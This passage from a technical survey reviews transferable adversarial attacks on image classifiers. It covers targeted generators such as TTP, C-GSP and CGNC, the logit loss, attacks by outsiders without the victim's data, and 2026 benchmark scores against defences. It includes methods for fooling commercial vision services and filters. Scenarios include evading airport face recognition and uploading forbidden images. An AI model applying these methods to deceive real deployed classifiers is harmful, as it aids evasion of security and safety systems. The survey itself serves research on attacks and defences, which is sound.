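The iterative attacks ran for 100 rounds, so too little computation probably doesn't explain their weaker results. Using a generator isn't enough either, since the relativistic attack uses one and does little better than DIM and slightly worse than SSP. BIA's advantage comes from combining a generator with a loss on features. An ImageNet surrogate has no output for a particular aircraft, so changing its prediction may have little effect on the victim's, but the two models may still share middle-layer features.

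BIA's effect depends on the victim's architecture, even with domain-agnostic attention, its best variant. Accuracy falls to 15–25% on the three ResNet-50 victims but stays at 40–62% on the other six, which add a mechanism for reweighting features.

BIA gave mixed results on four sets of smaller images. With VGG-16 as the surrogate and random normalisation, it lowers accuracy from 93.8% to 52.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 74.3% to 20.8% on its 100-class version, CIFAR-100. Accuracy falls much less on SVHN, a set of house numbers (96.0% to 88.0%), and on STL-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles (77.6% to 67.6%). The small drop on SVHN could be because house numbers are quite unlike ImageNet's objects, but STL-10's images are similar to ImageNet's, so similarity isn't the only factor.

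The fine-grained classifiers may not be fully independent of ImageNet, which would weaken these results as evidence that an attacker doesn't need the victim's data. Researchers often build such classifiers by further training an ImageNet network on a small specialised dataset. If the victims were built that way, they started with some of the same features as the surrogate. The same doubt applies to medical classifiers such as ChexNet. A cleaner test would use victims trained from random weights.

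The main experiments differ in where each set of images came from:

| Attack | Generator's images | Surrogate's training images | Victim's training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | ImageNet | ImageNet | ImageNet |
| AdvGAN, semi-white-box | MNIST or CIFAR-10 | same dataset (the surrogate is the victim) | same dataset |
| AdvGAN, black-box | MNIST or CIFAR-10 | same dataset, with the victim's answers | same dataset |
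| Naseer and colleagues, main tests | ImageNet, paintings or comics | ImageNet | ImageNet |
| Naseer and colleagues, ChexNet test | paintings, comics or X-rays | chest X-rays | ImageNet |
| LTP | ImageNet, paintings, comics or X-rays | ImageNet | ImageNet |
| BIA | ImageNet | ImageNet | birds, cars, aircraft or small images |

### Scores in 2026

The 2026 test by Wang and colleagues includes the relativistic attack, LTP and two newer generators. The Attentive-Diversity Attack (ADA) raises the surrogate's classification loss and shifts its attention away from the areas it relies on for the clean picture. It also takes a random code as input, so it can produce several perturbations for one picture. To train its generator, GE-AdvGAN makes copies of the adversarial example with altered frequencies, computes the surrogate's gradients on them, and uses the signs of those gradients to update the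 generator.

| Attack | VGG-16 | ViT | Adversarially trained model | Average, all 13 victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relativistic attack | 99.2% | 38.3% | 42.1% | 69.6% |
| LTP | 99.8% | 53.5% | 41.1% | 75.1% |
| ADA | 89.4% | 18.1% | 38.4% | 44.1% |
| GE-AdvGAN | 90.1% | 18.1% | 41.2% | 52.2% |

All four generators fool VGG-16 on at least 89% of pictures, and their averages differ mainly because of their results on the vision transformers and the defences. LTP reaches 94.1% on Swin, compared with 39.5% for ADA and 27.0% for GE-AdvGAN. HGD, a defence that tries to remove the perturbation, has almost no effect on LTP (97.3%) or the relativistic attack (94.8%), although it limits MI-FGSM to 17.9%. On the adversarially trained model, no generator does much better than one-step FGSM, which scores 40.0%.

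The two newer generators, ADA and GE-AdvGAN, score well below the two older ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that diverse perturbations and gradient editing help little against transformers, while a loss on features remains highly effective. But ADA and GE-AdvGAN also score only about 70% on ResNet-50, roughly 20 points below their scores on VGG-16. Part of the gap could therefore come from differences in how each generator's creators trained it.

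### The cost of training

Nearly all the computing time goes into training a generator, which then runs quickly. Poursaeed and colleagues measured 0.28 milliseconds per image on a graphics card, and Xiao and colleagues produced 1,000 small adversarial images in less than a hundredth of a second.

ImageNet's training set has about 1.28 million pictures. One pass over it, as in BIA, takes one surrogate gradient per picture, or 1.28 million in total. An optimisation-based attacker could use the same number of gradients as follows:

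| Optimisation-based attack | Gradients per picture | Pictures attacked for 1.28 million gradients |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM or MI-FGSM, 10 steps | 10 | 128,000 |
| MEF, 10 steps | about 200 | about 6,400 |
| Targeted attack, 300 steps | 300 | about 4,300 |
| OPS, heaviest setting, 10 steps | 9,010 | about 140 |

This calculation slightly understates the computation needed to train the generator. It leaves out the generator's forward and backward passes, as well as the surrogate's pass on the clean image, which the relativistic and feature losses require.

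Training on other images can require fewer gradients. Naseer and colleagues made ten passes over 80,000 paintings, which takes 800,000 gradients, while ten passes over 50,000 comics take 500,000. If 5,000 pictures are enough, as the tests with SqueezeNet suggest, ten passes would take 50,000, the same number MEF uses on 250 pictures.

For the 1,000 pictures in the 2026 test, MEF needs about 200,000 gradients, less than a sixth of one pass over ImageNet, and its average is slightly higher than LTP's (77.5% against 75.1%). An attacker with a few hundred pictures would therefore usually do better with an optimisation-based attack. For a million pictures, MEF would need 200 million gradients, while a trained generator would need none beyond those used to train it.

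## 2021 to 2026: Attacks aimed at a chosen class

Transfer success rates fall sharply when the attacker wants one particular wrong label. *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* reports that MI-FGSM, at a perturbation budget of 16, makes ResNet-50 predict a chosen class on 98.8% of images, but DenseNet-121 gives the same images that label only 3.4% of the time.

In this example, an attacker wants a picture of a panda to become a fire truck:

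| | Panda | Red fox | Fire truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate's scores, clean picture | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Surrogate's scores, altered picture | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Victim's scores, clean picture | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Victim's scores, altered picture | 4 | 6 | 3 |

The panda's score drops by 6 on both the surrogate and the victim, so the two models share a weakness. But the fire truck's score rises by 7 on the surrogate and by only 1 on the victim, which classifies the image as "red fox". An untargeted attack needs only a shared direction that lowers the correct label's score, because some other label then ranks first. A targeted attack also needs a shared direction that raises the chosen label's score above those of the 999 others.

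*On Success and Simplicity* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) argues that targeted transfer depends on features of the target class that many models learn and people can recognise. Without a limit on their size, its targeted perturbations began to look like the target. *Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2021) tested this idea by enlarging perturbations to the full pixel range and classifying them without the original image. For perturbations from a generator built on Inception-v3, a DenseNet gave the target class a mean confidence of 0.46 and a ResNet-152 gave it 0.35. For perturbations from MI-FGSM, the mean confidence was below 0.01.

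### TTP

TTP, the attack introduced in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, trains a separate generator for each target class. GAP and the relativistic attack train a generator to produce a label. TTP trains it to make altered pictures resemble real pictures of the target class, as the surrogate represents them. One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of ordinary pictures and a batch of real pictures of the target, such as fire trucks.
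2. Make randomly rotated, cropped, flipped or recoloured copies of the ordinary pictures.
3. Pass the pictures and the copies through the generator, smooth the results slightly and clip them to the budget.
4. Give these results and the unaltered fire trucks to the surrogate.
5. Compute the loss and update the generator's weights.

The loss has three parts. The first compares the surrogate's output for an altered picture, p, with its output for a real fire truck, q, after turning both into probabilities. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence in both directions:

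Σ p log(p/q) + Σ q log(q/p).

Suppose the surrogate gives a real fire truck probabilities of 0.80 for "fire truck", 0.15 for "tow truck" and 0.05 for everything else. An altered picture with probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 has a cross-entropy of 0.02 and a divergence of 0.48 from the real fire truck. A second altered picture, whose probabilities match the real fire truck's exactly, has a cross-entropy of 0.22 and a divergence of 0. The first picture is therefore better by cross-entropy, and the second is better by the divergence, which TTP uses. The paper argues that class boundaries differ from model to model, and that the distribution of the target class is a better guide.

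The second part of the loss makes the same comparison for the altered copies. The third part computes how similar the altered pictures are to the altered copies in the surrogate's feature space, does the same among the real fire trucks, and penalises the difference between the two patterns of similarity.

With an ordinary ImageNet surrogate, the "features" that TTP compares are the thousand class scores, so TTP still uses what the surrogate learned from labels. TTP also works with MoCo, a network trained without labels, and even then it beats GAP and the relativistic attack, which need a labelled classifier.

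Each generator trains for 20 passes over 50,000 ImageNet pictures, along with another 1,300 pictures of the target class. Including the altered copies, training takes about 2 million surrogate gradients per class. A 300-step attack uses the same number on about 6,700 pictures.

The table gives success rates averaged over ten target classes, with 49,950 pictures for each and a budget of 16. Po+Trip is an iterative attack whose loss is designed to stop the gradient from shrinking.

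| Attack | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 to VGG-19 | VGG-19 to ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 3.4% | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| DIM | 15.5% | 9.1% | 2.1% |
| Po+Trip | 19.4% | 12.0% | 3.2% |
| GAP | 71.7% | 58.5% | 15.8% |
| Relativistic attack | 73.6% | 64.6% | 16.2% |
| TTP, trained on paintings | 84.8% | 73.1% | 42.9% |
| TTP, trained on ImageNet | 81.6% | 78.2% | 45.9% |

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, most of TTP's lead over the iterative attacks comes from using a generator, since the 2017 generator GAP already reaches 71.7% on DenseNet-121. TTP's loss function helps most with VGG-19 as the surrogate, where it nearly triples the success rate. Paintings can replace the ordinary pictures with little drop in the success rate, but the 1,300 pictures of the target class still come from ImageNet.

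### Longer runs and the logit loss

Zhao and colleagues first posted their paper in December 2020, before TTP appeared, and added a comparison with TTP in a later version. They argue that earlier researchers had stopped iterative attacks too soon. Those researchers typically ran both targeted and untargeted attacks for 20 rounds or fewer. According to *Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* (2024), untargeted attacks converge in about 10 rounds and targeted ones in about 300.

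Zhao and colleagues combined momentum, TIM's smoothing and DIM's random resizing. Resizing alone produced substantial targeted transfer, while either of the others alone hardly helped. They also replaced cross-entropy with the logit loss, −z_t, where z_t is the surrogate's raw score for the target class. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and DenseNet-121 as the victim, the success rates were:

| Loss | 20 rounds | 100 rounds | 300 rounds |
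|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 26.9% | 39.4% | 42.6% |
| Po+Trip | 26.7% | 53.0% | 54.7% |
| Logit | 29.3% | 63.3% | 72.5% |

A researcher who stopped at 20 rounds would have seen almost no difference between the losses.

Their explanation is that the cross-entropy gradient vanishes. Its derivative with respect to the target's score is −(1 − p_t), where p_t is the target's probability, while the derivative of the logit loss is always −1. For a surrogate with two classes:

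| Target's lead over the other class | Target's probability | Size of gradient, cross-entropy | Size of gradient, logit loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 1 |

This can't be the whole explanation, because a signed step ignores the size of the gradient and the momentum formula divides by it. Written out for the whole picture, the cross-entropy gradient is

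−(1 − p_t) · (∇z_t − weighted average of ∇z_j over the other classes),

and both operations remove the factor in front. Two other differences remain. Cross-entropy spends part of each step pushing down whichever classes the surrogate ranks next, and this ranking may be specific to the surrogate. And once the lead reaches about 18, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the target's probability to exactly 1, so the part of the gradient that raises the target's score disappears altogether.

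*Logit Margin Matters* (2023) reports that under cross-entropy the target class's score lead over other classes grows quickly in the first few iterations, while the logit loss keeps widening it. But the logit loss also raises the scores of other classes. Later researchers therefore returned to cross-entropy but rescaled the scores first, and *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024) reports better results with this approach than with the logit loss.

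The logit loss isn't best for every target. When the target was the class the model already ranked second, cross-entropy succeeded on 89.9% of pictures and the logit loss on 83.8%. When the target was the lowest-ranked class, cross-entropy succeeded on 25.1% and the logit loss on 52.8%.

### Where each attack won

Zhao and colleagues compared their logit attack with TTP on ten target classes, using either ResNet-50 alone or four ResNets as surrogates:

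| Budget | Surrogates | DenseNet-121: TTP | DenseNet-121: logit | VGG-16: TTP | VGG-16: logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | one | 79.6% | 75.9% | 78.6% | 72.5% |
| 16 | four | 92.9% | 99.4% | 89.6% | 97.7% |
| 8 | one | 37.5% | 44.5% | 46.7% | 46.8% |
| 8 | four | 63.2% | 92.6% | 66.2% | 87.0% |

TTP leads by 4 to 6 points with one surrogate and a budget of 16. In every other setting, the logit attack does as well or better, with a lead of up to 29 points. Zhao and colleagues suggest that TTP depends on producing recognisable patterns of the target class, which takes a larger budget. Those patterns are also easier to see. In a visual comparison at a budget of 16, *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) describes TTP's perturbations as more suspicious to a human inspector than those of iterative attacks, which resemble noise.

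The result also depends on the surrogate, and the logit attack works well with a ResNet. When Zhao and colleagues used VGG-16 instead, the attack reached 11.2% on ResNet-50, far below the 45.9% that TTP achieved with the similar VGG-19 in the TTP paper's own tests. The logit attack never exceeded 5.3% with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. The claim that simple attacks match trained generators therefore holds only for some surrogates.

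They also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returns up to ten labels, with 100 pictures built on an ensemble of four architectures. The target class appeared among the labels for 18% of the pictures made with the logit loss and 7% of those made with cross-entropy. The correct label was missing for 51% of the pictures with either loss.

### One generator for many classes

Targeting any ImageNet class with TTP requires a thousand generators, one for each class. C-GSP (Yang and colleagues) uses a single generator for many classes by giving it the target class as a second input. In each training step, the attacker samples unlabelled images and random target classes, and minimises the surrogate's ordinary cross-entropy loss for those classes. The generator's output passes through ε · tanh, which keeps the perturbation within the budget. Unlike clipping, tanh doesn't cut off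 the gradient abruptly at the limit.

A single generator performs worse as the number of classes grows, so Yang and colleagues split the thousand classes among 20 generators. They gave each generator 50 dissimilar classes because similar classes interfered with each other during training.

With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and targets drawn from all thousand classes, C-GSP had an average success rate of 29.1% across six victim models, compared with 2.0% for the 300-step logit attack. With eight target classes, the averages were 51.1% and 3.2%. The gap was smaller with a ResNet-152 surrogate, at 47.0% and 8.9%. Once trained, C-GSP's generator took about 15 milliseconds per image on Inception-v3, while the logit attack took 3.9 seconds.

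*CLIP-Guided Generative Networks for Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (Fang, Kong and colleagues, 2024) replaced the class number with a description. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, encodes the phrase "a photo of a" plus the class name, and the generator, CGNC, takes this encoding as input. Cross-attention layers then use the encoded text to process each part of the image. The reported average gains over C-GSP are 10.1 points with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and 17.9 with ResNet-152.

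Only part of that gain comes from the text. When Fang and colleagues removed the cross-attention and went back to plain class numbers, the generator still fooled VGG-16 on 56.6% of pictures, compared with 45.9% for C-GSP and 63.4% for the full CGNC. One possible reason is that CGNC also trains on augmented copies of the pictures, as TTP does. Some of their figures for C-GSP are also lower than those originally published. With the original figures, the average gains shrink to about 2 and 11 points.

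CGNC handles large numbers of classes better than C-GSP. Five CGNC generators with 200 classes each do about as well as 20 C-GSP generators with 50 each. The attacker can also fine-tune CGNC for a single class. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the fine-tuned version fooled ResNet-152 on 62.0% of pictures, compared with 34.5% for the older GAP and 16.4% for TTP. TTP's advantage over older generators therefore also depends on the surrogate.

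### Classes that the generator hasn't seen

C-GSP and CGNC learn a fixed list of targets. *Any Target Can be Offense* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) introduced GAKer, which instead takes a picture of the target as its second input. A frozen surrogate without its final classification layer extracts features from this picture for the generator. The loss uses cosine similarity, without labels, to pull the features of both the altered picture and the perturbation alone towards those of the target picture.

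Sun and colleagues trained GAKer on 200 classes with 325 images each, then aimed it at other ImageNet classes. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it succeeded on 26.0% of images against VGG-19, 23.8% against DenseNet-121 and 1.4% against ViT. C-GSP averaged 0.08%, but the comparison is not very informative because C-GSP has no way to learn a code for a class outside its training list.

The new target classes were absent only from the generator's training. If the surrogate was a standard ImageNet classifier, it had already learned features for all thousand classes from labelled pictures. A stricter test would also keep the new classes out of the surrogate's training data.

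### What the attacker needs from the target class

Inkawhich and colleagues had earlier developed the Feature Distribution Attack (FDA), which searches separately for each picture but first trains small classifiers to recognise the target class from the surrogate's features. An optimisation-based attack can thus need as much data as a generator:

| Attack | Images needed in advance | What represents the target class |
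|---|---|---|
| Logit attack | none | the surrogate's output for the class |
| FDA | a labelled dataset | classifiers trained for the class |
| TTP | 50,000 ordinary pictures or a set of paintings | about 1,300 pictures of the class |
| C-GSP | unlabelled pictures, from ImageNet or elsewhere | the surrogate's output for the class |
| CGNC | unlabelled pictures, from ImageNet or elsewhere | the class name and the surrogate's output for the class |
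| GAKer | 65,000 pictures from 200 classes | one picture of the class for each attack |

The logit attack, C-GSP and CGNC need no pictures of the target class because whoever trained the surrogate already used such pictures. If the surrogate has no output for the target class, an attacker who has pictures of that class could in principle still use GAKer, or TTP with a surrogate trained without labels.

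### Targeted attacks in the 2026 test

After 2021, researchers improved iterative targeted attacks mainly by varying the picture or its features more in each round:

- ODI renders the picture on the surface of a random 3D object before computing the gradient.
- SU, from *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022), attacks the whole picture and a random crop together, and makes their features similar.
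- CFM stores features of clean pictures and randomly mixes them into those of the altered one, as *AutoAugment Input Transformation for Highly Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2023) describes.
- Everywhere Attack divides the picture into small regions and attacks them together, so that the perturbation covers every area a victim might attend to.

Wang and colleagues tested these attacks along with L2T, the untargeted attack that learns its transformations, and two newer generation-based attacks, M3D and AIM. M3D trains its generator against two surrogates and reduces the disagreement between them, while AIM adds the content of a picture associated with the target. The third column gives the average over the seven undefended victim models other than the surrogate, ResNet-50.

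| Attack | ViT | Seven unseen, undefended models | HGD defence | Average, all 13 victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2T | 41.5% | 77.6% | 86.8% | 56.6% |
| M3D (generator) | 32.5% | 61.9% | 80.2% | 46.8% |
| Everywhere Attack | 23.0% | 54.0% | 56.3% | 41.3% |
| CFM | 21.6% | 47.6% | 54.2% | 37.7% |
| TTP (generator) | 8.0% | 36.6% | 57.8% | 29.9% |
| AIM (generator) | 12.2% | 28.7% | 30.3% | 23.2% |
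| ODI | 5.4% | 21.9% | 31.6% | 21.9% |
| Logit attack | 2.4% | 14.6% | 32.6% | 14.8% |
| SU | 0.9% | 5.4% | 3.4% | 10.8% |

L2T, an untargeted method, beats Everywhere Attack by 15 points on average, although the paper's text calls Everywhere Attack the best transformation attack. BSR, also untargeted, averages 23.6%, ahead of both ODI and SU. A transformation therefore doesn't have to be designed for targeted attacks to do well in them.

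The scores don't settle the dispute between TTP and the logit attack. Here TTP fools its own surrogate on 71.1% of pictures and the logit attack does so on 57.2%, whereas earlier tests found 97.0% for TTP on ResNet-50 and more than 95% for the logit attack on two other surrogates. The implementations must differ in some way. When an attack introduces a new loss, Wang and colleagues run it on top of MI-FGSM by default, which lacks the random resizing that mattered most to Zhao and colleagues. That could explain weak transfer, but not the low rate on the surrogate itself.

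Vision transformers remain harder to attack than convolutional networks. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* reports average success rates of 0.4% to 10.3% for the plain logit attack over four transformers, depending on the surrogate. Using several surrogates doesn't necessarily help. In the 2026 test, the basic ensemble attack on four convolutional networks succeeded on less than 1% of pictures against each transformer, although Liu and colleagues had made targeted transfer work with ensembles of convolutional networks. SASD-WS, which also retrains the surrogate, averaged 42.2%.

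All the defences except HGD stop almost every targeted attack. No attack in the table has a success rate above 0.4% on the adversarially trained model or randomised smoothing, 3.5% on NRP or 2.9% on DiffPure. In the wider test, OPS is the exception, with reported rates of 36% to 49% on these four defences. Those figures look more like untargeted success rates and are probably an error.

The near-zero rates on the adversarially trained model also support the suspicion that much of the 40% that untargeted attacks score there is ordinary error, since a model's ordinary mistakes rarely match the attacker's chosen class. Even light adversarial training can block nearly all targeted transfer. TTP, with its usual budget of 16, reached only 0.6% on a ResNet-50 trained against perturbations of size 1. C-GSP reached 32% to 40% on three other adversarially trained models, but their developers had trained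 them on adversarial examples made on separate models, which seems to give much weaker protection against targeted transfer.

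## 2020 to 2025: Attackers without the victim's training data

Nearly all the attacks described so far give the attacker a surrogate trained on the victim's dataset, with the victim's labels. In *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) questioned whether an attacker who knows nothing about the victim model would have both the data and the labels. Companies often describe the type of model they use, but they rarely publish their labelled data. A real attacker should therefore know more about the victim's architecture than about its training images, but the usual experiment assumes the opposite.

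One of their examples is a hospital system that estimates pain from a patient's face. Someone seeking drugs has a reason to fool it and could collect pictures of faces to train a surrogate. But outsiders can't query the system, and medicine has many ways of defining and grading pain, so the attacker would have to guess which labels it uses. Antivirus products raise the same problem because each sorts malware into its own changing list of families. A failed attempt may also alert the defender. An attacker who gets only one try needs a reliable estimate of how likely the attack is to work.

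### Partial overlap in images and classes

Richards and colleagues varied the fraction of classes that the surrogate and the victim shared and, within those classes, the fraction of training images they shared. They used Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet (100 ImageNet classes at 84 by 84 pixels). Each model trained on half the classes and half the images, so the researchers could change the overlap without changing the size of the training set. The surrogate and the victim always had the same architecture.

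They attacked with PGD for up to 1,000 steps and measured success as the fall in the victim's accuracy on the shared classes, so the victim's ordinary mistakes didn't count. The perturbation budget was 0.3, which is about 77 on the 0-to-255 scale if pixel values run from 0 to 1. They then computed the correlation between success and each kind of overlap, where 1 means success rises in step with overlap and −1 means it falls in step as overlap rises.

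| Dataset | Classes | Correlation with shared classes | Correlation with shared images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.66 | −0.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | −0.31 | 0.81 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 100 | 0.22 | 0.82 |

Some of the correlations were unexpectedly negative. Attacks on CIFAR-10 tended to work better when the models shared fewer images, and attacks on CIFAR-100 when they shared fewer classes. On Mini-ImageNet, attacks succeeded 35% of the time when the models shared half their classes and three-quarters of their images, more than at any neighbouring setting. Richards and colleagues say they have no theory to explain these patterns. The correlations measure only how steady each trend is, so a value of 0.81 doesn't mean that shared images make a large difference.

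On CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, results also varied more between runs when the models had fewer classes in common. An attacker who is unsure of the victim's labels therefore doesn't know what average result to expect, and the result of any single run is also less predictable.

The two models were trained on separate halves of the same dataset, so they share no images, but this still counts as complete overlap under the grading by Suya and colleagues. Like the 2013 experiment on MNIST, this experiment tests whether transfer depends on the two models having seen the same individual images. It doesn't test what happens when the attacker's images come from a different source.

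### A surprise about adversarial training

Richards and colleagues also trained both the surrogate and the victim on adversarial examples and concluded that this defence can help the attacker. On Mini-ImageNet, victims trained this way were usually less accurate under attack than ordinary victims, by up to 5.9 percentage points. The gap grew as the two models shared fewer classes (a correlation of −0.55) but was almost unrelated to how many images they shared (0.01).

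By the paper's own measure, the drop in accuracy, the attack did less damage to the hardened models. A hardened model can lose less accuracy and still end up less accurate under attack, because adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean pictures. Suppose the attack cuts an ordinary victim's accuracy from 80% to 50% and a hardened one's from 65% to 45%. The hardened model loses 20 points instead of 30, but is still 5 points less accurate under attack.

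In this experiment, the defence therefore lost more accuracy than it saved, but it did not make transfer easier. Richards and colleagues suggest that adversarial training overfits to the attacks a developer can generate from their own set of classes. That may be part of the reason, but the loss of clean accuracy must be too.

### Hiding some of the surrogate's classes

Richards and colleagues developed masked PGD to make the attack less dependent on the surrogate's classes. At each iteration, the attacker takes 100 random selections of the surrogate's class scores, computes a signed step with each selection hidden, and averages the results. Each selection simulates a victim with a different list of classes. A perturbation that relies on one easy confusion, such as between two dog breeds, stops working whenever one of those classes is hidden.

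The method takes 250 steps with 100 gradients each, or 25,000 gradients per picture, nearly three times as many as OPS at its heaviest setting. With this method, the number of shared classes almost stopped affecting success on CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, and success rose steadily with the proportion of common images.

An attacker could use this to estimate their chances by training two models with few common classes and no common images, attacking one using the other as the surrogate, and treating the success rate as a lower bound. This bound holds only if the victim's images resemble the attacker's as closely as two halves of one dataset resemble each other.

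### The same data with different starting weights

At the opposite extreme, Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, gave the attacker the victim's training set, architecture and training method. They trained one surrogate and 100 victims on MNIST, all identical except for their random initial weights. They then made 100 adversarial examples from each of 1,000 test digits and counted how many of the 100 victims each example fooled.

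The standard deviation of this transfer rate was 0.18 across all 100,000 examples, but averaged only 0.02 among examples made from the same picture of a digit. Whether an example transferred therefore depended far more on the original picture than on the particular perturbation.

Katzir and Elovici use this to question how dangerous transfer attacks are. Published success rates are averages over many pictures, but some attackers need to know whether an attack will work on one particular picture. Their example is a person who wants to walk through an airport without its face-recognition system identifying them. Such a person won't accept an 80% chance of success, because it leaves a one-in-five chance of being caught. They argue that nobody can predict the outcome for a given picture without knowing the victim's parameters, and that the threat is therefore smaller than researchers believe.

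The attack they chose makes prediction harder than necessary because it places each example very close to the surrogate's decision boundary, where a slight difference between two models can change the outcome. An attacker who wants transfer would instead use the whole perturbation budget, as Demontis and colleagues recommend.

The small spread within each digit also helps attackers who can choose which picture to use. They could train several surrogate models and keep only the pictures that fool all of them. This makes success more likely, though not certain. It doesn't help the traveller, who can use only their own face, but it would be enough for someone uploading thousands of forbidden images, who loses little if a filter catches half of them.

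### Surrogates trained on twenty pictures

The attackers in both of these studies have thousands of labelled images. In *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs*, Li, Guo and Chen (2020) allowed the attacker a few dozen images at most, and usually no more than 20 from two classes. They worked in the no-box setting and also ruled out downloading a model trained on the victim's dataset.

An ordinary classifier trained on so few pictures memorises them instead of learning what distinguishes the classes. Even with data augmentation and other standard remedies, VGG and ResNet classifiers reached only 68.5% and 63.7% accuracy on new pictures from the two classes, where guessing would give 50%.

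Li and colleagues therefore used auto-encoders as surrogates. An auto-encoder has an encoder that turns a picture into a compact code and a decoder that turns the code back into a picture. If it only has to reproduce its input, it can do so without telling one class from another, so they gave it harder tasks:

- Rotation: the network receives a picture turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and has to output it upright.
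- Jigsaw: the network receives a picture cut into four shuffled tiles and has to put it back together.
- Prototypical reconstruction: the attacker picks one picture from each class as its prototype, and the network has to output the prototype of whichever class its input belongs to.

Only the third task uses labels. Given any of ten pictures of cats, the network must produce the same chosen cat, and given any of ten pictures of dogs, the same chosen dog. For a picture x from class c, the loss is

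‖Dec(Enc(x)) − prototype of class c‖².

The network has to separate the classes to lower this loss for every picture. The strongest version has one encoder that feeds 20 decoders, each with its own pair of prototypes. Used as a classifier, it reached 73.1% accuracy on new pictures.

An auto-encoder has no class probabilities to attack, so Li and colleagues defined one from distances. The probability of the correct class is

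p = exp(−d₀) / Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ),

where d₀ is the squared distance from the network's output to the correct prototype, and the sum also includes prototypes from the other class. If the squared distances to two prototypes are 1 and 3, the correct one has a probability of 0.88. If the attack reverses those distances, the probability falls to 0.12. The attacker lowers p with 200 rounds of I-FGSM, then runs 100 rounds of ILA, the attack on intermediate features, on the encoder's output.

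The table gives the average accuracy of eight ImageNet classifiers on 5,000 altered pictures, so lower is better for the attacker.

| Surrogate | Budget 20.4 | Budget 25.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean pictures) | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| Ordinary classifier, 20 pictures | 81.6% | 81.3% |
| Ordinary auto-encoder, 20 pictures | 65.1% | 57.8% |
| Jigsaw, 20 pictures | 54.4% | 46.0% |
| Rotation, 20 pictures | 53.4% | 45.4% |
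| Prototypes, one decoder, 20 pictures | 45.7% | 33.9% |
| Prototypes, 20 decoders, 20 pictures | 43.1% | 31.3% |
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million pictures | 39.2% | 36.3% |

At the larger perturbation budget, 25.5, an auto-encoder trained on 20 pictures lowers the victims' accuracy more than a ResNet-50 trained on their entire dataset. But the comparison favours the auto-encoder, because its attack added ILA while the ResNet-50 attack used I-FGSM alone, which transfers poorly. Both budgets are also above the usual 16, and the auto-encoder depends more on a large budget. Reducing the budget to 20.4 raises the victims' accuracy by 11.9 points for the best auto-encoder and by only 3.0 for ResNet-50.

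Li and colleagues also attacked Clarifai's commercial celebrity-recognition service. With surrogates trained on ten pictures of two people, they reduced its accuracy from 100% to 15.4% at a budget of 25.5 and to 33.7% at 20.4. With Arcface, a face-recognition model trained on millions of pictures, they reduced it to 14.3% and 21.9% at the same budgets. The small surrogates were again the weaker choice at the smaller budget.

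This attack fits the strict definition of the no-box setting, but the attacker's few pictures closely match the victims' training data. In the ImageNet tests, the pictures to be altered came from ImageNet's validation set, ten per class, and the rest of each surrogate's training pictures apparently did too. An attacker who took their own photographs might do worse. They would also have to train a new surrogate, for up to 15,000 steps, for each small group of pictures.

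### A game against every possible victim

Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Example Games*, wanted a generator that would work against a whole class of possible victims. GAP and similar attacks train the generator against a fixed surrogate, so it can exploit weaknesses peculiar to that model. In an adversarial example game (AEG), the surrogate keeps learning to classify the generator's output correctly. Whenever the generator finds such a weakness, the surrogate learns to correct it, and the generator has to find something else. The objective is

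max over g, min over f in F, of the average of ℓ(f(g(x, y, z)), y),

where g is the generator, f the surrogate, ℓ the loss, x a picture with label y, and z a random input. The generator's output must stay within ε of x. F is the hypothesis class, the set of models to which the victim might belong, such as all DenseNets.

The order of "max" and "min" means that the generator has to do well against whichever classifier in F has the lowest loss on its adversarial examples. If that classifier has an average loss of 1.2 on the final examples, every other model in F has an average loss of at least 1.2 on them, including the victim, which the attacker has never seen.

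The game has an exact solution for linear classifiers that score a picture as w · x and choose between labels of +1 and −1. The best surrogate minimises the average of

log(1 + exp(−y(w · x) + ε‖w‖₁)),

and the generator's reply is x − y · ε · sign(w), provided that none of the surrogate's weights is zero. This is the FGSM step, computed on a classifier trained to resist it. The term ε‖w‖₁ is the most that such a step can change the score.

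Bose and colleagues prove that the general game has an equilibrium, at which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Their proof assumes that the generator can produce any perturbation within the budget and that F is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two models in F is also in F. Neural networks with a fixed architecture don't form a convex set, so the theorem motivates the attack but doesn't guarantee that it will work in practice.

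A surrogate trained only on adversarial examples may also end up unlike any real victim, because developers want their models to classify ordinary pictures well. Bose and colleagues therefore add a second term,

λ · (average of ℓ(f(x), y) over a reference dataset),

which rewards the surrogate for classifying clean pictures correctly. They found a λ above zero essential for the strongest attacks. The reference dataset must resemble the victim's training data, for example by coming from the same distribution, but it doesn't have to contain the same pictures. This version of the no-box setting gives the attacker far more data than Li and colleagues do.

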